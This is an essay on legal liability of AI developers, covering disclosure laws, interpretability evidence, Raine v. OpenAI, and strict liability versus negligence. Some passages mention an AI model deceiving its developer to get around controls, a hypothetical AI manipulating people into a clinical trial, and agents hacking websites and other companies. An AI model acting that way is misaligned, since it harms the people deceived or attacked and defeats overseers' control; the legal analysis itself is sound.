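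A developer of large language models can comply with both laws using today's techniques, because the laws require documents and reports about its practices. It can admit in them that it does not know why its model behaves in a certain way. In California, the developer must report if it discovers that its model deceived it to get around controls, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. The statute does not require the developer to have a method that would reliably reveal such deception.

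Neither law would compensate the pharmacy's customer. State attorneys general enforce both laws, and a wrong dose is far below the laws' threshold of harm. The published documents could still help a claimant in a negligence case, since a developer that promises to run a test before every release will find it hard to argue later that the test was impractical.

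## Does studying a model's internals increase its developer's liability?

Suppose a developer's interpretability team finds signs of a dangerous tendency in a model's activations shortly before the model goes on sale. If the company deals with the problem, the research will usually reduce its liability, because fewer people will be hurt. If it releases the model unchanged and somebody is injured, the team's report could be the claimant's best evidence. A company that fears this may prefer not to study its models' internals.

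### How research becomes evidence

The research can increase the company's liability in several steps:

1. The company now knows about the tendency, so it cannot easily argue that harm of this kind was unforeseeable.
2. A jury can compare what the company did with a specific warning, which makes a breach easier to prove.
3. The report may help to prove causation, since it shows that the model can do what the claimant says it did.
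4. The company may have to pay punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation in order to punish. Ramakrishnan cites the usual American standard of reckless indifference, or conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk.
5. The claimant can obtain the report through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents.

According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, defendants may face extensive discovery into their internal testing and risk assessments even in cases they win. If a company has its lawyers commission the research, it can often keep the lawyers' correspondence secret, but not the underlying facts.

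California's rule on punitive damages also creates a temptation to keep bad news from executives. To get these damages from a company, a claimant generally has to show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrongdoing or approved it, so the executives' ignorance may protect the company.

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks and from disclosing what they find. Developers already have commercial reasons to avoid bad publicity, and liability gives them another. Manufacturers of toxic substances have long had the same incentive, but regulators can order them to test their products and report the results. Ramakrishnan thinks AI regulation is still too weak to compel such testing and reporting. He finds that especially worrying because society depends on developers to discover what their models might do.

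The same incentive is behind Rane's "foreseeability paradox", in which the companies best able to foresee a model's harms have the least reason to try, because a harm that nobody investigates may remain legally unforeseeable. OpenAI has a public safety scorecard and Anthropic's system cards report many unflattering results, so Rane exaggerates when she writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no analyses of how their models could go wrong. But the companies choose most of the tests and decide which results to publish.

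### A probe that is usually wrong

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot encourages people to stop taking a prescribed drug without seeing a doctor. It trains a linear probe to detect such conversations from the model's activations. On test conversations, the probe flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The developer runs it on 100,000 real conversations about prescriptions, of which 1 per cent are harmful.

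| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The share of alarms that are true is

900 / 5,850 ≈ 15%

Only 900 of the 5,850 conversations that set off alarms are dangerous, so a claimant's lawyer who told a jury that the developer had known of 5,850 dangerous conversations would be exaggerating more than sixfold. The developer would still be ignoring 900 real cases if it dismissed the alarms because most are false.

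At this point the developer knows only that the probe flagged 5.85 per cent of the conversations, not that 1 per cent of them are harmful. The probe would flag just as many if none were harmful and its false-alarm rate on real conversations were 5.85 per cent, slightly higher than in the tests. The alarms therefore give the developer a reason to suspect a problem but don't prove that there is one.

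The developer's first duty would be to check the flagged conversations. A pharmacist reviewing a random sample of 200 would find about 31 harmful ones. At three minutes per conversation, the review would take ten hours, a small burden compared with the injuries it might prevent. The developer would then know that the tendency is real and roughly how common it is, even if nobody could explain it.

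Blocking everything the probe flags would interrupt 4,950 harmless conversations, so the developer could instead have a second model review the flagged conversations before the user sees the answer. If this reviewer stops 95 per cent of the harmful conversations it receives and 2 per cent of the harmless ones, it will stop 855 harmful conversations and 99 harmless ones. About 90 per cent of the conversations it stops would therefore be harmful. A developer that had this option and did nothing would have great difficulty defending itself against a claim by any of the users in those 855 harmful conversations.

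### Does ignorance protect a developer?

Negligence also covers what a developer should have known. Even without the probe, the developer could have read 500 random conversations about prescriptions. The chance that none of them would be harmful is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so a court could easily find that the developer should have discovered the problem.

If only one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, however, a sample of 500 would almost certainly include no harmful ones. Ignorance is a better defence when a harmful tendency is rare or hidden, which is also when research on a model's internals could add most to ordinary testing.

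The financial incentive depends on how often victims can prove their case. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden flaw that would cost its victims $50 million. Looking for the flaw costs $2 million and fixing it costs $20 million. A developer that looks, and fixes whatever it finds, expects to spend

$2m + 20% × $20m = $6m

If it doesn't look, and victims have a 30 per cent chance of winning, it expects to pay

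20% × 30% × $50m = $3m

The developer saves money by not studying the model's internals, although studying them would spare victims an expected loss of $10 million. If victims had a 70 per cent chance of winning because they could prove that the developer should have known, not studying the internals would cost the developer an expected $7 million, and studying them would be cheaper.

A claimant's chances may improve as interpretability tools become more common. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about tugboats without working radio receivers. Few tugs carried them, but the court still found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer therefore cannot rely on its rivals' failure to use probes as a defense. The paper adds that American courts may give weight to voluntary standards, such as the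 risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Unlike the radio, which was known to pick up storm warnings, an interpretability tool may miss the flaw in question, so the claimant would have to show that the tool would probably have found it. A rising standard of care could discourage companies from being the first to adopt a tool, because if the tool works, courts may expect them to use it on every later model.

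A developer that deliberately avoids the truth may be guilty of wilful blindness, which American courts treat as equivalent to knowledge in some areas of law. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that saw the 5,850 alarms and cancelled the pharmacist's review might come close to meeting this test, though it could reply that it thought most of the alarms were false. The doctrine would not apply to a developer that never built a probe.

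Research can also help a developer's defence. OpenAI won *Walters* partly because of evidence that it led the industry in reducing false statements. Ramakrishnan notes that under a negligence rule, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that careful testing offers some protection, which they could not do under strict liability. He doubts that strict liability would remove the incentive to stay ignorant. Claimants would still have to prove causation, so a company's evidence that its model causes harm would help them, and evidence of recklessness could still lead to punitive damages.

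Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that thorough documentation makes AI safer and reduces developers' costs. They cite research on nuclear power, based partly on interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of safety management can significantly reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. But regulators require nuclear operators to keep many such records, so the research provides little evidence about whether a company would keep them voluntarily. Kierans and colleagues also describe how Japan's nuclear industry complied with formal procedures before the Fukushima disaster while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge".

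American evidence law gives some protection to a company that makes repairs after an accident. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, though she can use it to show that the repair was feasible if the company denies this. A developer can therefore add a filter after an injury without admitting fault. The rule has two important limits:

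- It covers only measures taken after the claimant's own injury. Someone hurt in June can use a repair that the developer made in May after an earlier accident.
- Many federal courts apply it to the repair but not to the investigation that led to it, so an interpretability team's report could still be evidence.

The rule is narrower in California's state courts. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the rule does not apply to strict product liability claims. The best-known lawsuit against OpenAI includes such a claim.

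### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in California on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that OpenAI did too little testing of the model involved, GPT-4o, and already knew of the danger.

Ramakrishnan reports the allegation that Altman moved the launch to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day, which cut the safety evaluation to a week. Altman also allegedly "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, further alleges that unnamed employees overrode recommendations to delay the launch.

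The complaint alleges that OpenAI's executives knew that, without safeguards, features encouraging emotional attachment would endanger minors. It also alleges that the company's systems tracked Adam's decline but never intervened. According to the complaint, five days before the launch, OpenAI removed an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm and instead instructed the model to stay in the conversation. No court has yet decided whether any of these allegations are true.

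If OpenAI had tested for longer and found the danger, the parents' first complaint would be weaker, but their second would be stronger unless the company had also acted on the results. Without monitoring, the company could not have tracked Adam's decline, but his parents could have sued it for failing to monitor.

OpenAI denies liability. In its answer of November 2025, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the company said that its tests covered users' mental health and that GPT-4o "passed that testing". It also said that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). PC Gamer quotes OpenAI's argument that the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use". It is hard to reconcile the tests with the claim that his use was unforeseeable,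 since a company that tests how its model responds to people in distress presumably expects some of them to use it. However, defendants often make alternative arguments that are inconsistent with each other.

The case is at an early stage, and by early December 2026 there appeared to be no trial date or ruling on the merits. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists it among the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". A judge agreed in February to coordinate 12 lawsuits, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents claimants, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October.

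In another case, OpenAI relies more directly on what it did not know. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that a woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, and that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned. This argument would be harder for a company that scanned every conversation for signs of planned violence. Scanning might prevent some attacks, but after any attack it missed, lawyers would ask what the scan had shown.

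### Making it pay to look

The most direct remedy would be to require developers to investigate. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks but largely let them choose the tests. Ramakrishnan wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give officials or independent firms the power to check that they do. A developer could satisfy a vague rule with tests it expected to pass, while a fixed list of probes would soon be out of date. A rule about what happens after an alarm might be easier to write. For example, it could require a developer to review a random sample of flagged conversations within a week and record the result.

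Rane proposes presuming that a model is unpredictable unless open testing shows otherwise, which would put a developer that had never tested its model at a disadvantage in a lawsuit. She wants outsiders to be able to verify the data and code, in confidence if trade secrets are at stake, and would require a new review before anyone uses the model for a different purpose. The difficult case is a developer that publicly discloses a danger, fails to remove it and is then sued over it. If the disclosure counted only as proof that the developer knew of the danger, the presumption would give developers little reason to be candid. Rane also proposes a second presumption, against using AI at all where its decisions could seriously harm people. This would make it hard to justify using medical chatbots, including ones that prevent more injuries than they cause.

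Protected reporting could make investigations less risky. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but bad advice about prescriptions would normally fall below its threshold. US aviation law protects part of the investigation itself. People suing over a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on its probable cause as evidence, but they can use the investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI might protect a team's written opinion about why the probe raised alarms, while leaving the alarms and the conversations available to claimants. The rule would need to be narrow, or companies would label embarrassing documents as investigations to keep them out of court.

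A safe harbour limits the liability of companies that meet certain conditions. Kierans and colleagues use the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps American nuclear operators' liability for accidents, as a model for rewarding AI developers that adopt strict safety standards. They acknowledge that victims of a large disaster could go without full compensation, because the damage could exceed the cap. Rane would allow safe harbours only in extraordinary or low-risk cases. A more modest version could protect developers from punitive damages if they promptly reported and followed up what they found. Injured users would still receive compensation, and developers that didn't check the alarms would lose the protection.

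Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that lose a lawsuit after failing to investigate and disclose the harm or to hire credible independent investigators. In the example of the hidden flaw, an extra $60 million in damages would raise the expected cost of ignorance from $3 million to $6.6 million, slightly more than the cost of looking. He also suggests penalties for developers that cause a catastrophe after failing to use a precaution that a comparable company had adopted. The first company to use a new tool would then put pressure on its rivals as well as itself. But he doubts that any change to liability can fully counteract the incentive not to investigate, particularly where the harm would bankrupt the developer.

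Independent auditors could help with this if they do not depend on the developer's goodwill for access or future work. Rane warns against letting companies set their own standards, as critics say Boeing did, and would prefer outsiders to hold the test data so that developers cannot train their models to pass. An auditor with access to the activations could run the prescription probe even if the developer did not want to know the result. If the auditor also had to report the probe's alarms to a regulator, the developer would gain nothing by ignoring them.

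## How far should legal responsibility depend on explainability and controllability?

The legal risk a developer faces from its own research depends partly on what a claimant must prove. Scholars and legislators have proposed several liability rules for AI, which differ mainly in how much the developer's control matters.

| Proposed rule | Does it matter that nobody can explain the output? | Does the developer's control matter? |
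|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for abnormal danger | No | No |
| Negligence | No | Yes, the developer must use it reasonably |
| Professional standard | Only if competent professionals would have investigated | Yes, measured by what competent professionals do |
| Product liability | No | Partly, since a safer design may have been available |
| Liability for conduct that would be wrongful in a human | No | No |
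| Sharing by actual control | No | Yes, it decides who pays |
| Opacity as fault | Yes, if an explainable system would have done the job | Only the choice of system |

### Strict liability and its cost to other people

Weil wants the makers of frontier AI to pay for the harm it causes even if they took every reasonable precaution. In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that a company should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice. Weil replies that best practice may not be good enough, since Anthropic describes it as a subject of original research. A company could follow all of it and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. The company knows more about its model's weaknesses than any regulator does, and having to pay regardless gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

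Ramakrishnan also quotes an old argument from fairness, made in *Powell v Fall* (1880), a case about a haystack set on fire by sparks from a traction engine. The judge said that the public is better off without a machine that doesn't earn enough to pay for the damage it does. On this view, even a careful developer should pay for an accident, because the developer chose to take the risk and the victim, who was also careful, did not.

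Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because a developer would pay for all the harm its model does while other people keep much of the benefit. For example, a diagnostic chatbot might earn $30 million a year, cause $50 million of injuries however carefully its developer designs it, and prevent $200 million of harm to patients who pay almost nothing for it. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $20 million a year and withdraw the chatbot. Under negligence, the developer wouldn't pay for those injuries, because releasing the chatbot was reasonable, so it would stay available. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market in this way.

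Weil replies that customers should be willing to pay more for a product whose benefits outweigh its risks, and that the government can pay a subsidy where other people benefit. In the example, a subsidy of $40 million would turn the loss into a profit of $20 million. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy does not change the developer's incentive to offer or withhold particular kinds of answers. Suppose answers about rare diseases bring in $5 million of the revenue and cause $25 million of the injuries. The developer would raise its profit to $40 million by switching them off, even if those answers prevent $100 million of harm. A subsidy for each useful kind of answer would solve this, but he doubts that a legislature would enact one or that officials could run it.

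He also gives an example of how far a completely general rule would reach. A model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would expect the developer to pay for that. Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities would avoid this result, but someone would have to decide which capabilities qualify. The ability to attack a power grid autonomously probably does. The ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or even in simple code, is a less clear case. Ramakrishnan thinks the only sensible way to draw the line is to ask how much risk each capability creates and what justifies releasing it, which courts already ask in negligence cases.

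This difficulty is more serious for judges than for legislators, who often draw somewhat arbitrary lines, such as speed limits. Judges would also have to depart from precedent, because American courts have generally applied this kind of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them.

### A developer that cannot pay

Strict liability can also fail to encourage care when the possible harm is larger than the developer's assets. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model cautiously or boldly. Each release carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, which would cause $1 trillion of damage after the cautious release and $5 trillion after the bold one. The bold release is more profitable, and because either catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, liability gives it no reason to choose the cautious one.

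Suppose the developer is worth $800 billion and would earn an extra $2 billion from the bold release. Since it cannot pay more than it has, strict liability costs it the same either way:

| | Cautious release | Bold release |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | 1% × $1,000bn = $10bn | 1% × $5,000bn = $50bn |
| Expected payment, strict liability | 1% × $800bn = $8bn | 1% × $800bn = $8bn |
| Chance that a jury finds negligence | 20% | 90% |
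| Expected payment, negligence | 1% × 20% × $800bn = $1.6bn | 1% × 90% × $800bn = $7.2bn |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the bold release to gain an extra $2 billion, even though this adds $40 billion to the expected damage. Under negligence, being careful raises its chance of paying nothing. The bold release would then add $5.6 billion to its expected payments, more than the $2 billion gain, so it chooses the cautious release.

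The percentages in the third row are invented, and the result depends on them. The developer would give up the $2 billion of profit only if the bold release raised the chance of a negligence finding by more than 25 percentage points (2 ÷ 8). If juries found negligence 60 per cent of the time after a cautious release and 80 per cent after a bold one, the developer would still choose the bold one. The gap could plausibly be that small, because jurors who have just seen a trillion-dollar disaster may not believe that anyone was careful.

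A negligence rule is also worse for the victims after the catastrophe. If the cautious release goes wrong and the developer wins in court, the victims get nothing. Strict liability would give them 80 cents for each dollar they lost.

Compulsory insurance could make strict liability work better. If the developer had to insure the whole loss, and the insurer charged the expected damage, the premium would be $10 billion for the cautious release and $50 billion for the bold one. But a policy that paid up to $100 billion would not help, because either catastrophe would use up both the policy and the developer's assets. The policy and assets together would have to exceed $1.2 trillion before the bold release cost an extra $2 billion. Private insurers don't offer nearly that much cover. Weil adds that regulators would first have to estimate the most harm a system was likely to do, and that insurers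 would need better evaluations of models to set their premiums.

His own solution for uninsurable risks is punitive damages after a near miss. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, has trouble recruiting volunteers, and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company would compensate them and also pay for the risk that a similar system might have deceived people on a much larger scale.

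Suppose 100 near misses occur for every catastrophe. A 1 per cent risk of catastrophe then comes with one expected near miss. If the court charges a hundredth of the catastrophe's cost for each near miss, the developer expects to pay $10 billion after a cautious release and $50 billion after a bold one. It can afford either amount, so it has a reason to be cautious. If only one near miss occurs per catastrophe, the court would have to charge $1 trillion or $5 trillion. The developer could pay neither, so the incentive would disappear again. Weil accepts that his proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

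It would also require courts to put a dollar value on a disaster that did not happen. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the volunteers' injuries came to $10 million, a $10 billion award would be a thousand times that amount.

### Negligence, and the standards of a profession

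Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits general-purpose models because it applies to almost anything a developer might do carelessly, including storing a model badly or giving the wrong people access to it. It is also fairer to careful developers, who do not pay for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. Judges can also dismiss whole categories of claims early if allowing those claims would discourage something valuable.

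The main complaint against negligence is that it leaves too many victims without compensation. Some cannot prove carelessness, which is why Ramakrishnan wants a clear malfunction to count as evidence of it. Others are injured by failures that, on Weil's view, no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Still others have no claim because negligence law mostly protects people against physical injury and property damage. If a company's AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer, the customer loses only money. If a chatbot has a sexualised conversation with a child, the child may suffer only emotional harm. Ramakrishnan thinks existing negligence law gives no remedy in either case, even if the developer was careless. He would therefore extend the developer's duty of care to cover agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

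The law professor Bryan Choi has proposed judging AI developers by the standard that courts apply to doctors. Courts usually ask whether competent doctors would have done the same, rather than deciding for themselves which of two accepted treatments was better. This approach makes sense in a field where experts disagree and knowledge changes quickly, and it protects a developer who made a defensible choice that turned out badly. But Choi does not think AI is ready for it yet. He favours strict liability while the technology is new, and professional standards later for matters that call for expert judgement.

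Interpretability could play a modest role in a professional standard. If competent developers routinely investigated alarms from probes, a developer that ignored such alarms would fall short of the standard, even if an investigation might not have led to a full explanation.

One weakness, which Goldman saw in *Walters*, is that the largest companies would more or less set their own standard. They also have no equivalent of a medical licence to lose. But common practice is not always a defence, even for doctors. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that a doctor cannot rely on expert opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis. A judge could apply the same test if every developer left out a cheap filter.

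### Product liability and the AI LEAD Act

Catherine Sharkey, whom Ramakrishnan considers probably the most prominent defender of product liability for AI, developed her approach in a 2024 article on AI medical devices. Victims benefit because they do not have to reconstruct who decided what inside the company. The approach also puts the cost on the business that can change the design.

UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* raises the objection that an AI system may change after release, so it has no fixed design for a court to judge. This is less of a problem when a developer keeps each version of the weights, but a chatbot that remembers past conversations or searches the web can still behave differently from one week to the next.

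A more serious problem is that product liability leaves out models that nobody has sold or distributed commercially. Besides agents that a company uses internally, Ramakrishnan lists several situations that it would probably miss:

- A dishonest employee steals a model that the developer has not guarded properly, and uses it to kill people.
- The developer gives a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking whether criminals have infiltrated the tester's staff.
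- The developer publishes the weights with no commercial motive, and a teenager who downloads them comes to harm.

Negligence can cover all of these. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory holding anthrax can owe a duty to people whom a thief might kill with it. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks product liability can supplement negligence for AI but not replace it. He is open to a narrow form of strict product liability for outrageous behaviour, such as confirming a psychotic user's delusions. Sharkey's view may be similar. In a forthcoming article, she and Kenneth Abraham divide AI harms among product liability, strict liability, negligence and no liability at all.

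The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would settle by statute that AI systems are products. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. Individuals and state attorneys general could sue in federal court. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that a claim could rest on the availability of a reasonable alternative design, much as in the risk-utility test.

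The bill might also narrow the gap for models that nobody has sold. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines "developer" to include someone who produces a system for their own commercial use.

### Judging a model as if it were an employee

Companies increasingly give AI agents work that employees used to do. It would be odd if a company were liable when a clerk deceived someone but not when software doing the clerk's job did the same. Some scholars therefore propose vicarious liability, under which a company would be liable for its model's wrongs as an employer is for an employee's.

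But a model has no legal personality, so it cannot commit a wrong that the company would be liable for. It is also unclear who the employer would be, since the developer trains the model, the pharmacy deploys it and a customer gives it instructions. Even if courts treated the model as a person, they would have to decide how careful it should have been.

Suppose a model that reads scans misses 20 of 1,000 tumours, while careful radiologists miss 50. Any careful radiologist would have seen 5 of the 20. If courts hold the model to a human standard, the company is liable for those 5 patients, even though radiologists would have left 30 more patients undiagnosed. It is not liable for the other 15, even if an inexpensive change to the model would have found 10 of them. Courts could instead ask what a reasonable model would have seen. But to answer that, they would have to decide how good a model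 its developer should have built, which is already the issue in claims for negligence or defective design.

Rhode Island's S0358, a 2025 bill that does not appear to have become law, would avoid part of this problem by making the developer directly liable. It would cover injuries to people who were not using the model, where the model did something that would be a legal wrong if a human had done it. The claimant would not have to show that the developer was careless.

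This kind of rule works well for agents because courts already know what counts as trespass or theft. Claimants also do not have to argue about industry practice. But many wrongs depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for instance, normally requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. If a claimant had to prove that a model "knew" a statement was false, the case could depend on evidence about its activations that experts cannot yet give reliably. Legislators could avoid this by defining the wrong through outward conduct, such as giving a buyer information that the agent's own records contradicted.

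Ramakrishnan's extended duty of care uses the same comparison with human wrongs, but liability would still depend on whether the developer had been careful. If a careful developer's AI agent defrauds someone other than its user, the developer would be liable under a rule like Rhode Island's but not under Ramakrishnan's.

### Who had control?

Another approach is to divide responsibility among the companies in the supply chain according to what each could have prevented. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a university a copy of its weights. The university carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. It seems right that the university should pay, because the developer could not supervise the fine-tuning and had no reason to expect it to go wrong. Courts have reasoned similarly about ordinary components. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012),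 California's Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a sound part liable for dangers that came from other companies' products, partly because it doubted that anyone could insure against them.

Some people in the industry go further. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should attach to particular applications and not to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan, however, calls it indefensible to exempt developers completely from liability for misuse they could foresee. The pharmacy chatbot example supports Ramakrishnan's view, because the pharmacy can add a filter or a warning but only the developer can retrain the model.

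Dividing responsibility is risky for an injured person because each company can blame the other. Suppose a court awards the pharmacy's customer £50,000 and finds the developer 70 per cent responsible. If each company owes her only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, she gets £15,000 from the pharmacy. If both are liable for the full amount, she can collect £50,000 from the pharmacy, which can then try to recover £35,000 from the developer. Full liability protects her better, and the companies can negotiate over the risk in their contract.

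The AI LEAD Act combines the two ideas. According to Barnes & Thornburg, a deployer could be liable if it modifies a system without authorisation or misuses it, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and solvent.

Control is hardest to assign when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer cannot retrain or withdraw the copies afterwards, but it chose to publish them and could have tested beforehand how easily someone might remove the safeguards. Under negligence, a court could find that publishing a dangerous model was careless, or that it was justified because outsiders could use the weights for safety research and to defend their own systems. Under strict liability, a court would not weigh those benefits, and the rule deters developers less because it is difficult to trace an attack to a particular model.

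Weil points to an effect that no liability rule would address. By publishing Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta may have helped other companies catch up, which could have pushed the leading developers to rush out new products. Someone hurt by one of those products could not plausibly sue Meta.

### Opacity as a kind of fault

The remaining proposal would count opacity against the developer if an explainable system could have done the same job. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people often use black-box models for important decisions without gaining any accuracy. One of her examples was COMPAS, commercial software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, which did about as well as a few simple rules based on age and previous offences. A company that chooses an opaque system in such a case gains little, while the people it makes decisions about lose the chance to find and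 challenge mistakes.

The rule would rarely apply to a whole chatbot, because a chatbot has no explainable substitute, but it could apply to parts of what a chatbot does, such as the arithmetic in a dosage answer. However, opacity by itself rarely injures anyone. A wrong dose would hurt a patient just as badly if the developer could explain the error.

For that reason, it might make more sense to use opacity to shift the burden of proof. Courts already draw unfavourable conclusions about a party that destroys evidence. If a developer chose an opaque system when an equally good explainable one was available, a court could require the developer to prove that this choice made no difference to the outcome. If no such alternative was available, the claimant would have to prove her case in the usual way.

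### Bills in Congress

In September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked government websites and other companies, American legislators focused on AI agents. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that a company that recklessly makes an agent should be responsible if the agent shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that hacking laws may be hard to apply because they require proof of intent and were written for human offenders. He recommended strict liability for developers. Most of the other Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China.

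The next day Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the main federal law against hacking and create both civil and criminal liability. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes separate tests for two groups:

- **Operators** would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.
- **Developers** would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking.

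The test for developers is close to negligence, despite Ohm's advice. Leading models are now well known to be good at finding security flaws, so most frontier developers would find it hard to deny knowing that their models could hack. The argument in court would be about the developers' safeguards. The bill would not require anyone to explain why an agent attacked a particular target.

It is unclear whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they had, but their press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they had announced it.

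On 7 October, Democratic representative Lori Trahan published a draft "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Other proposals rely more on regulators. In mid-September senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) says the commerce secretary might get the power to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) adds that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state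 AI laws. If it also overrode state tort law, it could remove the legal basis of most American claims over AI injuries. An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would also impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, but according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would let states give people greater protection.

A bill proposed by Senator Cynthia Lummis would, according to PYMNTS, let developers whose products are used by licensed professionals claim immunity, but only if the developers publish a model card (a summary of a model's design, uses and limits) and the model's main design specifications. A doctor who knew that a model was weak on rare diseases could check its answers about them more carefully. But published specifications do not explain individual answers, and a patient could lose her claim against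 the developer because it had published information that only her doctor had seen.

None of these federal proposals appeared to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Six cases under four rules

The table shows whether the developer would probably be liable in six cases. It assumes that strict liability applies to everything a frontier model does. The last column applies the human comparison without Rhode Island's restriction to people who were not using the model.

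| Case | Strict liability | Negligence | Product liability | Wrongful in a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer left out a cheap filter, and a customer got the wrong dose | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the chatbot is a product | Yes, if a careful pharmacist would have got it right |
| The same error happened despite every known precaution, and the release was reasonable | Yes | No | Depends on the test for a defect | Yes, on the same condition |
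| The developer's own in-house agent hacked another company despite reasonable safeguards | Yes | No | No, because nobody sold it | Yes |
| A thief stole carelessly guarded weights and used them in an attack | Probably | Yes | No, because nobody sold them | Unclear, because a human directed the attack |
| A university fine-tuned a sound model carelessly | Yes | No | Probably not | Possibly |
| A model taught programming to someone who later became a hacker | Yes | No | No | No, since a human teacher would not be liable |

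A professional standard would usually give the same results as negligence, unless most competent developers also left out the filter. A rule based on control would mainly affect the university's case, by placing the loss on the university.

The rules lead to the most similar results in the case of the missing filter, where the choice between them affects how much the customer has to prove and what the lawsuit costs her more than whether she should win. The results differ most when the developer took reasonable care. Negligence with generous rules of proof would compensate most of the people whom strict liability would if most future injuries happen because companies skipped precautions. But if most result from failures that nobody yet knows how to prevent, negligence would leave many victims uncompensated, unless courts are willing to find that releasing the model was itself careless.
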